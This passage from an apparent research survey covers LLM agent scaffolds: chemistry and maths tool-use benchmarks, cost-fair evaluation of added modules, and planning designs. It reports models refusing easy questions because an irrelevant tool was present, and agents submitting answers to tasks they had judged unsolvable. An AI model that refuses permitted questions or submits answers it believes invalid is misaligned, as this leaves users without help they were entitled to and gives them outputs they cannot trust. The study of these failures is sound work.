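| Task (% correct) | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
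|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its structure | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Find starting materials for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculation problems | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

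Tools raised scores by 6 to 70 points on the four specialized tasks, but accuracy on exam questions fell in five of six comparisons. The exam sets are small, and the 6.7-point fall on graduate-level questions amounts to about six questions out of 93. But the scores are averages of three runs, and ChemCrow scored below the unaided models on the same sets.

A chemist and two doctoral students then classified the errors that the GPT-4o agent made on the specialized tasks and on the school and college exam questions. On the specialized tasks, more than 99% of the 102 errors were tool errors. The agent picked the right tool and used it properly, but the tool, often a small neural network, returned a wrong answer. On the exam questions, more than 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning errors. The agent's general approach was sound, but it made a mistake at an intermediate step, for example by misapplying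 a fact or by choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent made more such slips because it had to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output at once, and because some of that output was confusing. They did not test either explanation.

These results suggest that a tool helps when it supplies information or computation that the model lacks and is itself reliable. How reliable it has to be depends on the model. Suppose the model alone answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability p. If it relies on a tool instead, it has to send the right input (probability a), the tool has to return the right result (r), and the model has to use that result properly (u). The tool raises accuracy if

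a × r × u > p

For reaction products, a and u were close to 1, so the agent's accuracy of 78% was roughly that of its prediction tool and far above the model's own 12%. A tool that finds the right starting materials only 42% of the time still helps a model that never finds them. But if each of the three steps succeeds 97% of the time, overall accuracy is 91%, which is worse than using no tool if the model gets 99% alone. And for many exam questions no tool has the answer, so the model must do the same reasoning as before with more text in its context window.

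### Google's test against stronger baselines

Prompted tool use performed poorly in its first large test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) reports 342 experiments with GPT-3 and three Google models. The models had not been trained to use tools and learned how from three, five or seven examples in the prompt. The experiments compared five strategies for using a search engine or a calculator, including one modeled on Toolformer, which places tool calls inside sentences.

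Earlier studies had often used a weak baseline, in which the model follows the tool-using format but has to make up the tool's output. The Google team kept this baseline and added ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which scored higher in about half of the comparisons between the two. On average, the strategies with tools did no better than the baselines, and a baseline without tools scored highest in ten of the 16 combinations of model and test. Tools did not help on harder questions either, such as those about obscure people and places, except when the smallest model had a calculator.

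Overall, the tools also multiplied the number of input tokens by five to ten and the number of output tokens by two to five. On questions that needed a search, GPT-3 used 353 input tokens without tools and between 1,793 and 3,839 with them, depending on the strategy.

The condition suggested by ChemToolAgent needs a third part, which is that the model can operate the tool. A search engine is fairly reliable and has information about obscure people that GPT-3 lacks, so the original condition doesn't explain this result. The team's analysis of 50 errors points to the model's use of the tools. On search tasks, about 60% of the errors came from a wrong query, 30% from faulty reasoning about a good result and 10% from a wrong or irrelevant search result. With the calculator, 80% came from a wrong input.

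Jacovi reached a similar conclusion in a later summary for Google, *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (2024), which describes training models to use tools as more promising than showing them a few examples. Search-R1 and the other trained systems in the previous section support this. The Google result is now out of date as an assessment of tools, but it is still a good reason to compare an agent with the best method that doesn't use tools.

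### Reasoning models in chemistry

Tools still raise accuracy on specialized chemistry tasks. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 reasoning models on 1,078 tasks across chemical research, including designing molecules, planning syntheses, running simulations and identifying compounds from measurements. Each model ran as a plain ReAct agent with tools for the relevant field. Programs graded the results, which avoids the problem ChemCrow's team had with using a model as judge.

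Every model did better with tools. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with them and 0.239 without. The weakest scored 0.302 with tools and 0.148 without. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because in the 50 optimization tasks an agent gets credit only for reaction conditions it tried, and a model without tools can't try any. But these tasks make up less than 5% of the total, so they explain little of the gap.

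The best score is still slightly more than half, and many of the remaining errors come from operating the tools and reading their results. In one simulation, a model chose a set of mathematical functions that could not describe the molecule's electric charge properly. All six calculations finished without an error message, but the answer was wrong. In another task, a tool reported that a proposed molecule had the wrong formula, but the model still ranked it first as the "most plausible real compound". Seven design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to say so, but the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that the requirements could not be met.

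Models predicted reaction yields poorly even with tools. The best model did no better than a program that always predicts the same number. One reaction included an additive that might disable the catalyst. GLM-5.3 dismissed this possibility as "speculative" and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%.

Training a model to use chemistry tools can make up for its smaller size. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter agent that scored 91.8% on six kinds of single-step chemistry task. It beat ChemCrow, as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both used the tools in a ReAct loop. It also picked the right tool more often, especially in complex tasks.

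How a tool returns its results can matter as much as the tool itself. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of groundwater and other natural waters. For each of 200 multiple-choice questions, the agent had to write an input file, run the program, find the right value and choose among four answers, all within 24 steps. The output could exceed 800,000 characters. The agent received up to 100,000 characters of it in one version of the test, and in the other an outline from which it could open the sections it wanted.

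| Model (% correct) | Best score without PHREEQC | With PHREEQC, outline of output | With PHREEQC, text of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

With the outline, the three strongest models read 11% to 57% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by 7.5 to 9.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash Preview spent so many steps looking through the output that it didn't answer 150 of the 200 questions. Both versions used the same simulator and questions, so the difference comes entirely from how well each model could operate the tool.

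More reasoning did not substitute for tool use at the lengths the team tried. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its output from 8 to about 1,130 tokens per question, but raised its score by only six points. The model read about 110,000 tokens per question when it ran as an agent, so the test doesn't show what a similar amount of reasoning would achieve.

Zhang and colleagues also stress that tools can introduce errors. With the outline, the five stronger agents got 99 questions wrong that the same models had answered correctly without PHREEQC. But most of those earlier correct answers look like lucky guesses. Answering directly, the models scored between 27% and 42% on questions with four options, where chance alone would give 25%. If an agent's result had no connection to the model's earlier answer, an agent that fails on 16% of all questions would also fail on 16% of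 those the model had got right. Across the five models, this would produce about 102 such errors, close to the 99 observed.

### Easy and hard problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives better evidence that tools can lower accuracy, because models answer many of the questions correctly nearly every time without them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested models on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems. Each model attempted every problem eight times without tools, and a problem counted as simple for that model if at least half of the attempts succeeded. They then let the model decide whether to use tools.

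With tools, the average accuracy of six models available through company interfaces fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points on simple problems and gained 51 on hard ones, while GPT-5.2 lost four and gained six. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception because it improved on both, by two points on simple problems and 45 on hard ones.

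Sorting problems by how the model did in eight attempts exaggerates the contrast. A model that happened to do well in those attempts would probably do a little worse in another eight, with or without tools, and one that happened to do badly would do better. This might explain a fall of one or two points, such as Qwen3-32B's, but is unlikely to explain one of 11. The inequality above also predicts this pattern, since a model that scores 98% alone has almost nothing to gain from a tool and three ways to go wrong.

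Tools can lower accuracy even for a model trained to use them. ReTool-32B, which learned to solve competition problems with a code interpreter, scored 98.1% on simple word problems without tools and 91.8% with them, making about three calls per problem.

### Calls that models do not need

Most of these losses would disappear if models called tools only when they needed them, but models are poor at judging when they do. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the six company models made an average of 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per hard one. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved more than 90% of the time without help. When none of the available tools was relevant to the question, leading models still called a tool in about 20% of cases, and open models did so in 37.5%.

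Other studies also find that models make unnecessary tool calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) counted 1,482 calls by Llama-3.3-70B on 750 easy tasks. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38.2% of arithmetic questions. The study also found that models could call tools too often in one subject and too rarely in another, so a general instruction to call tools less often is unlikely to fix the problem. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.5 did not reliably distinguish helpful calls from useless or harmful ones.

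According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompts that discourage tool calls reduce them even on hard tasks, where the model needs the tool. Making Llama-3.3-70B reason before it acted cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it described the calls it would make but then failed to produce a valid one.

Training seems to work better for reducing unnecessary tool calls, though it may also be part of their cause. When the reward depends only on the final answer, as in Search-R1, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it makes ten calls or none. Zeng and colleagues found that tool use grew by 65% during such training. When they changed the reward to favor correct answers with fewer calls, tool use fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy.

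A tool can lower a model's accuracy even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and gave six models one related tool that could not answer them. For example, a model with a tool for looking up the current weather had to say which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

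Unnecessary calls explain only part of this fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, but it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. More often it declined to answer. Without tools, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Models seem to treat the tool's description as a limit on what they may talk about. Accuracy fell most when the tool was most closely related to the question, as when a model with a tool for definite integrals had to find an indefinite integral.

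The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers and Llama 3.3 70B more than half, while GPT-OSS 20B lost about one point and Grok 4.1 Fast none. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions recovered most of the lost answers and raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but it also led models to skip some calls they needed. The Python interpreter that made a reasoning model perform worse in the previous section may have acted the same way.

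### From one tool to many

A larger set of tools is more likely to include the right one, but it also gives the model more chances to pick a wrong one. Claude's decline beyond 30 to 50 tools, mentioned in the previous section, is one sign of this.

Comparisons between chemistry agents don't isolate the effect of the number of tools. ChemToolAgent has 11 more tools than ChemCrow and beat it on both specialized tasks and exam questions. With GPT-4o, ChemToolAgent scored 71.0% on school and college questions, compared with 43.3% for ChemCrow. But Yu and colleagues had also improved six of ChemCrow's tools and added a much better web search. Their new tools also filled gaps in what ChemCrow could do. ChemCrow could name only 2% of molecules from their structure, while ChemToolAgent could name 70%. At least up to about 30 tools, what the tools do seems to matter more than how many there are.

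Designers of larger systems usually avoid showing the model every tool at once. Liu and colleagues divided 75 chemistry tools among seven servers, so that an agent working on a synthesis did not also have to read about tools for analyzing crystals. *CheMatAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first searches its whole pool for relevant tools and shows the language model only those. The model then decides whether to call any of them. Anthropic's tool search works on the same principle.

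A shortlist of tools saves tokens and makes the choice easier, but it contains the tools most closely related to the question. In tests by Paturi and colleagues, these tools lowered accuracy the most when the model did not need them. The search that builds the shortlist should therefore be able to return no tools.

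## How can an added module be tested fairly on a fixed budget?

A higher score after adding a module may come from the module's design or just from the extra tokens it uses, so a fair test gives a simpler system the same budget. Researchers have to decide which resource to count and then work out what the module costs. That cost depends on how the agent rereads its history and on what the provider charges for repeated text.

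### Retrying as a baseline

Extra attempts alone can greatly raise accuracy. AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, solved almost no contest problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cited these figures in *AI Agents That Matter* to argue that tests of agents must control for cost.

The researchers re-ran three agents on a version of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, that includes example tests for each problem. Reflexion has the model write down why its program failed before it tries again. LDB debugs the failed program, and LATS searches a tree of alternatives. The researchers compared these agents with three strategies that have no such modules. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, whenever its program fails the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature,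 which controls how randomly the model picks each token. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. As far as Kapoor and colleagues knew, no paper introducing a new agent had tested any of these strategies on HumanEval, so it was unclear whether reflection and debugging had produced the reported gains.

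The simple strategies depend on the example tests to determine when to stop. The three agents used the same tests, so the comparison is fair, but retrying would help less on a task with no signal of failure. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that reflection and debugging might help on problems harder than HumanEval's.

### How a gain became a deficit

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalyzes a 2025 debate experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li, in which five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The scores are averages over 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

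| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.670 |
| Debate among five copies, two rounds | 0.715 |
| Majority vote over five attempts, no debate | 0.747 |

Debate is 4.5 points better than one attempt but 3.1 points worse than a vote. The apparent gain splits into two parts:

(debate − one attempt) = (debate − vote) + (vote − one attempt)

The scores above give 0.045 = −0.031 + 0.076. Having five answers instead of one raised the score by 0.076, and the discussion lowered it by 0.031.

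The vote counts the answers that the five copies gave before they read each other's, so anyone who runs the debate already has it for free. It also uses less than half the tokens. For a debate with K agents and T rounds, where each agent rereads the question and the others' latest answers, the number of independent attempts that would use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

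where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five agents and two rounds, k is 10 + 20r, or between 10 and 30 attempts. A vote over that many attempts might have done better still, so the deficit of 3.1 points is, if anything, too kind to debate.

### What to hold fixed

"The same budget" can mean several things. PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), a method for comparing teams of agents with simpler systems, records six resources for both systems. This accounting also works for any module.

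| Resource held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Thinking tokens, which the model writes while reasoning | The text each system reads, such as other agents' messages |
| Total tokens, read and written | The price, since written tokens cost more than read ones |
| Money | The amount of computation, since prices vary by provider and over time |
| Delay | The amount of work done in parallel |
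| Number of independent attempts | The length of each attempt |
| Calls to tools and verifiers | The tokens used between calls |

No test can equalize all six resources at once, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to state, before seeing any results, which ones they will match, and to report the others. They should compare each resource separately and never add tokens to dollars.

How the budget is measured can change which method or model looks better. In PACE's experiment, debate trailed a vote by 1.5 points when the budget counted all tokens and led by 0.2 when it counted only written ones, although both differences could be due to chance. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most accurate models for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but among the most accurate for its price on only one.

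Token use can be an even poorer guide to delay. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed ChemCrow and Toolformer on two computers. When ChemCrow worked on large molecules, a program that calculates their three-dimensional shapes took 85% to 88% of the running time. In Toolformer, the language model took 77% to 88%. A token limit would therefore control most of Toolformer's delay but very little of ChemCrow's on large molecules. Delay also depends on which steps can run at the same time. Five independent attempts can, but the second round of a debate has to wait for the first.

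A fair test also gives both sides the same tools and verifiers. In the PACE audit, one specialist team of agents scored 96.5% on a financial benchmark, against 57.0% for a vote over single attempts, but the team had special tools that the single attempts lacked. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the team and how much from its tools.

### A rule that works in one direction

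Two agents rarely use exactly the same number of tokens, but a fair comparison doesn't require an exact match. Suppose an agent with a planning module uses 100,000 tokens per task and solves 60% of tasks. If a plain agent solves 60% with 80,000 tokens, the planner gives no gain at that budget, because the plain agent does as well with fewer tokens. If the plain agent solves 57% with 80,000, the result is undecided, since another 20,000 tokens might have raised its score to 60%. The comparison shows a gain from planning only if the agent with the planner beats a plain agent that uses at least 100,000 tokens.

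Under PACE's rule, there is evidence of a gain only if the system with the added module beats a baseline that spends at least as much. The rule excludes a gain if a baseline that spends no more does as well. About a fifth of the 516 multi-agent setups in PACE's audit met neither condition, so they were undecided.

The rule makes it easier to reject a gain than to confirm one. If even one simple system does as well, the module wasn't needed. But a module that beats one simple system, such as a longer run, might still lose to another, such as a vote among several attempts. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot, and a single plain attempt is a poor one.

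### What an extra step costs

By the formula in the first section, an agent that rereads its history reads nb + dn(n−1)/2 tokens over n steps, where b is the length of the starting text and d is the number of tokens added per step. With a 2,000-token start and 500 tokens added per step, ten steps read

10 × 2,000 + 500 × 45 = 42,500 tokens

and fifteen steps read

15 × 2,000 + 500 × 105 = 82,500 tokens.

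An agent that takes 50% more steps therefore reads 94% more tokens. Two agents allowed the same number of steps in a test may use very different numbers of tokens.

Suppose a memory module inserts 800 tokens of notes into every prompt. Over ten steps this adds 8,000 tokens, for a total of 50,500. The plain agent would read 2,000 + 10 × 500 = 7,000 tokens in an eleventh step, which is fewer than the module adds. Its total is 49,500 tokens for eleven steps and 57,000 for twelve. The notes give a gain if the agent using them for ten steps beats the plain agent given twelve, and no gain if the plain agent does as well in eleven.

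These sums leave out the tokens the agents write and any model calls the module makes to write its notes or choose among them. Counting those calls would give the plain agent more steps. They are easy to overlook because, as *Total Cost of Agency* (2026) points out, common agent frameworks don't show the cost of inserted text. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), plain web agents got fifteen steps and agents with modules got ten, which only approximately matched their token use because it varied from task to task. In the example here, giving the plain agent fifteen steps would be fair only if the module used 4,000 tokens per step.

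### How cached text changes the cost

Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for it on most of its models. But the discount covers only the beginning of a prompt, up to the first token that differs from an earlier prompt, as *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains. *TurnCost* (2026) gives the cost of a run of T steps as

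Σₜ [ p_cache · hₜ + p_in · (Cₜ − hₜ) + p_out · oₜ ]

where Cₜ is the length of the prompt at step t, hₜ is the part of it that comes from the cache, oₜ is the number of tokens written, and each p is a price.

In the example, the model reads 6,500 new tokens and 36,000 cached ones over ten plain steps. At a tenth of the price, the cached tokens cost as much as 3,600 new ones, so the total is 10,100 full-price tokens. This leaves out the model's output and a surcharge for storing text in the cache. An eleventh step adds the equivalent of 1,150 full-price tokens. The cost of the 800-token notes now depends on where they are in the prompt and whether they change.

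| The 800 tokens of notes | Added cost over ten steps, in full-price tokens | Extra plain steps for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| No discount for cached text | 8,000 | 1 |
| Same notes each time, at the start of the prompt | 1,520 | 1 |
| New notes each time, at the end of the prompt | 8,000 | 6 |
| New notes each time, at the start of the prompt | 40,400 | 23 |

In the last case, each prompt differs from the previous one starting at the first tokens, so every step incurs the full price of the entire history. All four rows use the same number of tokens, but a fair baseline could be allowed anywhere from 11 to 33 steps, depending on the row.

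Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, measured such effects in more than 20,000 runs of coding agents. One common way to save tokens is to replace all but the latest ten tool results with a short placeholder. This cut the cost by 19% for one model and 25% for another when cached text had no discount, but raised it by 116% and 87% when cached text was billed at a tenth of the normal price. The cost rose because, after the tenth result, every new step changes an old part of the prompt, and everything after the change loses its discount.

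Removing B tokens pays for itself only if

R · c · B > (1 − c) · S

where R is the number of model calls still to come, c is the price of cached text as a fraction of the full price, and S is the length of the text after the removed part. If an agent removes 1,000 tokens that stand before 5,000 others, and c is 0.1, each later call saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens, but the removal costs 4,500 at once. The run would need more than 45 further calls to come out ahead.

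This formula assumes that the agent behaves the same way afterward. In the experiments, agents with less information often took more steps, which used up some or all of the savings. Researchers therefore have to measure the cost of whole runs instead of calculating it from prompt length.

Adding text to the prompt can mislead in the opposite way, because counting commands can make a module seem to save work when it raises the cost. When Yang and colleagues put relevant code into the prompt at the start, the agents issued 18% to 34% fewer commands to read and search files, but the runs cost 33% to 42% more, with cached text billed at a tenth of the usual price. The agents did not fix measurably more bugs.

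Even the measured bill can be wrong if two versions of an agent run side by side on one server, because each can get a discount on text that the other has cached. On one benchmark, the added code seemed to raise the cost by only 8%, but the increase was 36% without the discounts that came from other runs.

Short benchmark tasks also leave out some of the cost of rereading. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that cached reading made up as much as 73% of the bill in long sessions. The real sessions they studied averaged about 100,000 to 140,000 tokens, while their benchmark runs averaged 19,000 to 62,000. A benchmark may therefore understate the cost of a module that adds text to every prompt.

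### Cost per correct answer

When one system is both more accurate and more expensive than another, a single number combining accuracy and cost helps to compare them. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the expected cost of one attempt, C, by the probability that it succeeds, R. If attempts are independent and succeed a quarter of the time, it takes four on average to get a correct answer, so the cost per correct answer is C/R = 4C. If a system never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

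In Anthropic's test with the video game maker, described in the first section, the model alone cost $9 and the full scaffold $200. Even if the scaffold always worked, the model alone would be cheaper per working program, on average, if more than 4.5% of its attempts succeeded (9/0.045 = 200). Its one recorded attempt failed, but a first attempt would fail more than 95% of the time even at a 4.5% success rate.

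This measure implicitly assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer without effort. A game that doesn't respond to the controls is easy to reject, but a wrong prediction of a reaction yield is hard to spot. The measure also applies to one problem at a time, so an average over a benchmark can mislead. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a success rate of 50%, but more attempts won't help it solve the rest. A module that solves a few of those tasks may be worth a large share of the budget.

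A plot of accuracy against cost separates a module's benefit from the effect of spending more. The systems that matter are on the frontier, meaning no other system is both cheaper and at least as accurate. Kapoor and colleagues also count mixtures of systems. If one agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and another solves 60% at $3, sending half the tasks to each solves 50% at an average of $2. An agent with a new module that costs $2 per task therefore has to solve more than 50% to be an improvement, even if no existing agent costs exactly $2.

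Kapoor and colleagues recommend showing dollars on the cost axis when the results are meant to help people choose a system to use, because substitutes such as the number of active parameters can mislead. Two open models of the time looked equally expensive by that measure, but one provider charged twice as much for one as for the other. For scientific questions about what makes a design work, they prefer measures such as computation, which don't change when a provider cuts its prices. Yang and colleagues report new input, cached input and output separately, which serves both purposes because readers can apply their own prices.

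### One-off costs

Some modules are expensive to set up but cheap to run. If setting up a module costs F and each task then costs v, the average cost per task over n tasks is F/n + v. A module that takes $500 to tune and 10 cents per task to run costs $5.10 per task over 100 tasks, but 10.5 cents per task over 100,000.

Setup spending can also lower the cost of each task. Kapoor and colleagues tuned the prompts of a system that retrieves documents for HotpotQA questions, aiming to use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The tuned version cost 53% less per task with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama-3-70B than the standard versions. The savings covered the cost of tuning after 1,350 tasks, which is a tiny number for a product with millions of users but more than a researcher with 200 questions would need to run.

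Of all setup costs, papers most often leave out those of failed designs. A team that tries 20 modules and publishes the best has paid for all 20, and the winner may have been lucky. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated this with designs that were no better than the baseline. A test that ignored the search wrongly found a gain 24.6% of the time when the search covered 20 designs, compared with 2.4% for a single design. Testing the winner on separate tasks lowered the rate for 20 designs to 2.0%. Including the search raised the total budget to 5.83 times the cost of the final test. A fair baseline would get a similar budget for tuning its prompt or number of attempts.

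### Differences between runs

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, because the software draws tokens at random. Kapoor and colleagues found that model outputs varied even at a temperature of zero, and ran each agent five times. Costs vary too, since an agent that gets stuck may take many more steps. *TraceBench* (2026) therefore plots the spread of both accuracy and cost over five runs.

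Repeating runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. If a system solves half of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If two such systems are tested on separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so even a gain of 10 points could be luck. Many published gains are smaller. Testing both systems on the same tasks usually reduces the uncertainty, because some tasks are hard for any system. In the PACE audit, 53 apparent gains over a single attempt disappeared when the baseline became a vote, and only 15 of them had clearly exceeded chance in the original comparison.

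Careful testing is expensive because every module and every baseline needs several runs on many tasks. *DeltaSelect* (2026) tries to make it affordable by choosing, from an existing benchmark, the tasks that are most informative about a change when each runs only once. It keeps the selection within a fixed budget and reports the score and the cost together. This makes it practical to test each change to an agent before adopting it, but a small set of tasks can still miss a small gain.

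## Does writing a plan first help?

A written plan helps some agents and harms others, and much depends on how the scaffold uses it. If the scaffold only puts the plan in the context window, results hardly change. Scaffolds do better when they carry out several planned steps at a time and replan when something unexpected happens, which can also save tokens. Small models often do worse with a plan unless they have been trained to write and follow one.

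### Four ways to plan

A ReAct agent plans one step at a time as it works. In a plan-and-execute design, the model writes all the steps first and an executor carries them out. A third kind of scaffold returns to the planner when something goes wrong, and a fourth adds a rater that reviews the work and can send it back.

| Design | What it can save | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning inside the loop | A separate planning call | One model call per action, repeated actions, short-sighted choices |
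| Full plan, then execution | Model calls, drift away from the task | A stale plan, a budget split among too many steps |
| Replanning after surprises | Steps wasted on a stale plan | Extra calls, frequent changes of direction |
| Planner, executor and rater | Wrong answers that would otherwise go out | Several calls per round, rejection of sound work |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends writing a full plan first for well-defined tasks with known tools. The executor can then be a cheaper model, and independent steps, such as the two population searches in the Norway task, can run in parallel. But if the first search finds a table that already gives the ratio, an executor with a fixed plan will still do the second search and the division.

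Replanning solves this problem but gets slower as the run goes on, because the planner must read a growing record of actions and failures. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a controller for robots and similar agents that decides whether to call the planner. When it calls the planner, it also sets how many tokens the planner may read and how long the call may take.

The plan itself usually takes few tokens. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), agents that planned first and had the plan verified used 7% to 27% more tokens than ReAct agents on airline and retail tasks, depending on the model. Most of the increase came from planning, which added 10% to 13% without the verifier. The agents also took 8% to 46% longer. *Plan Before Search* (2026) reports that a search agent's list of sub-questions took up only 3% of its tokens, while the documents it retrieved took up 76%. The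 3% figure can understate how much planning adds to token use, because a plan with more sub-questions leads to more searches.

An early comparison, *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested ten models on tasks that needed one to three tools, such as identifying the garment in a photograph and looking it up on Wikipedia. Models that wrote the whole plan at once consistently did better than those that chose one step at a time, although the gap was smaller for stronger models. These tasks suit full plans unusually well because their few, predictable steps leave little time for a plan to become outdated.

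### Plans that agents do not follow

On longer tasks, agents often abandon their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on ALFWorld, two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It compared a ReAct agent with and without its own plan in the prompt. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the plan raised the success rate in six and lowered it in six, never by more than 4.4 points.

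A program checked whether each agent carried out its planned steps in order, with other actions allowed in between. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents did so in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. On ALFWorld, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. These figures are rough, because two people who judged a sample of runs often disagreed, and the program's results differed from theirs about as often.

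The team also built executors that enforce the plan. The table shows the success rates of one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Design (success rate, %) | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 |
| Plan revised when needed after each step | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| Subgoals assigned to separate workers | 84.0 | 44.2 |

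Enforcement helped far more on ALFWorld than on real software. The main results don't report token use alongside success rates, and the last design makes model calls to run a coordinator and workers, which a ReAct agent doesn't have. Some of its lead may therefore come from using more tokens. Another executor did even better on ALFWorld (91.8%), but it attempts each task several times with different plans and picks one result.

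Completing a plan is also different from completing the task. With separate workers, the agent finished every planned step in 37% of ALFWorld tasks but solved 84% of them. With a plan revised along the way, it finished every step each time but solved 63%. A language model's grades for the plans were almost unrelated to success (the correlation was never above 0.18). However, most kinds of plan averaged over 2.4 out of 3, so there was little variation in quality that could affect success.

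### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) is the largest direct test of planning designs with leading commercial models. It compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace registered the predictions and analysis before collecting the data. The test covered five models and 139 questions, 53 from the easier Level 1 and 86 from Level 2. Starace planned 6,255 runs, with each model attempting every question three times under each scaffold.

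The first scaffold was a standard ReAct agent. The second, planner-actor-rater, had one model play three roles. The planner wrote the next steps, the actor carried them out with tools, and the rater accepted or rejected the answer. If the rater rejected it, it gave a reason and the planner revised the plan. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a full plan without access to tools, then followed it from a fresh prompt.

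The table gives accuracy without the runs that Starace flagged for a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

| Model (% correct) | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: planner-actor-rater | Level 1: planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: planner-actor-rater | Level 2: planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
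| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Changing only the scaffold, from ReAct to planner-actor-rater, raised Opus's Level 2 score by 28 points, from 0.56 to 0.84. On Level 1, its scores with the three scaffolds were within three points of each other. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only four points on Level 1 and six on Level 2.

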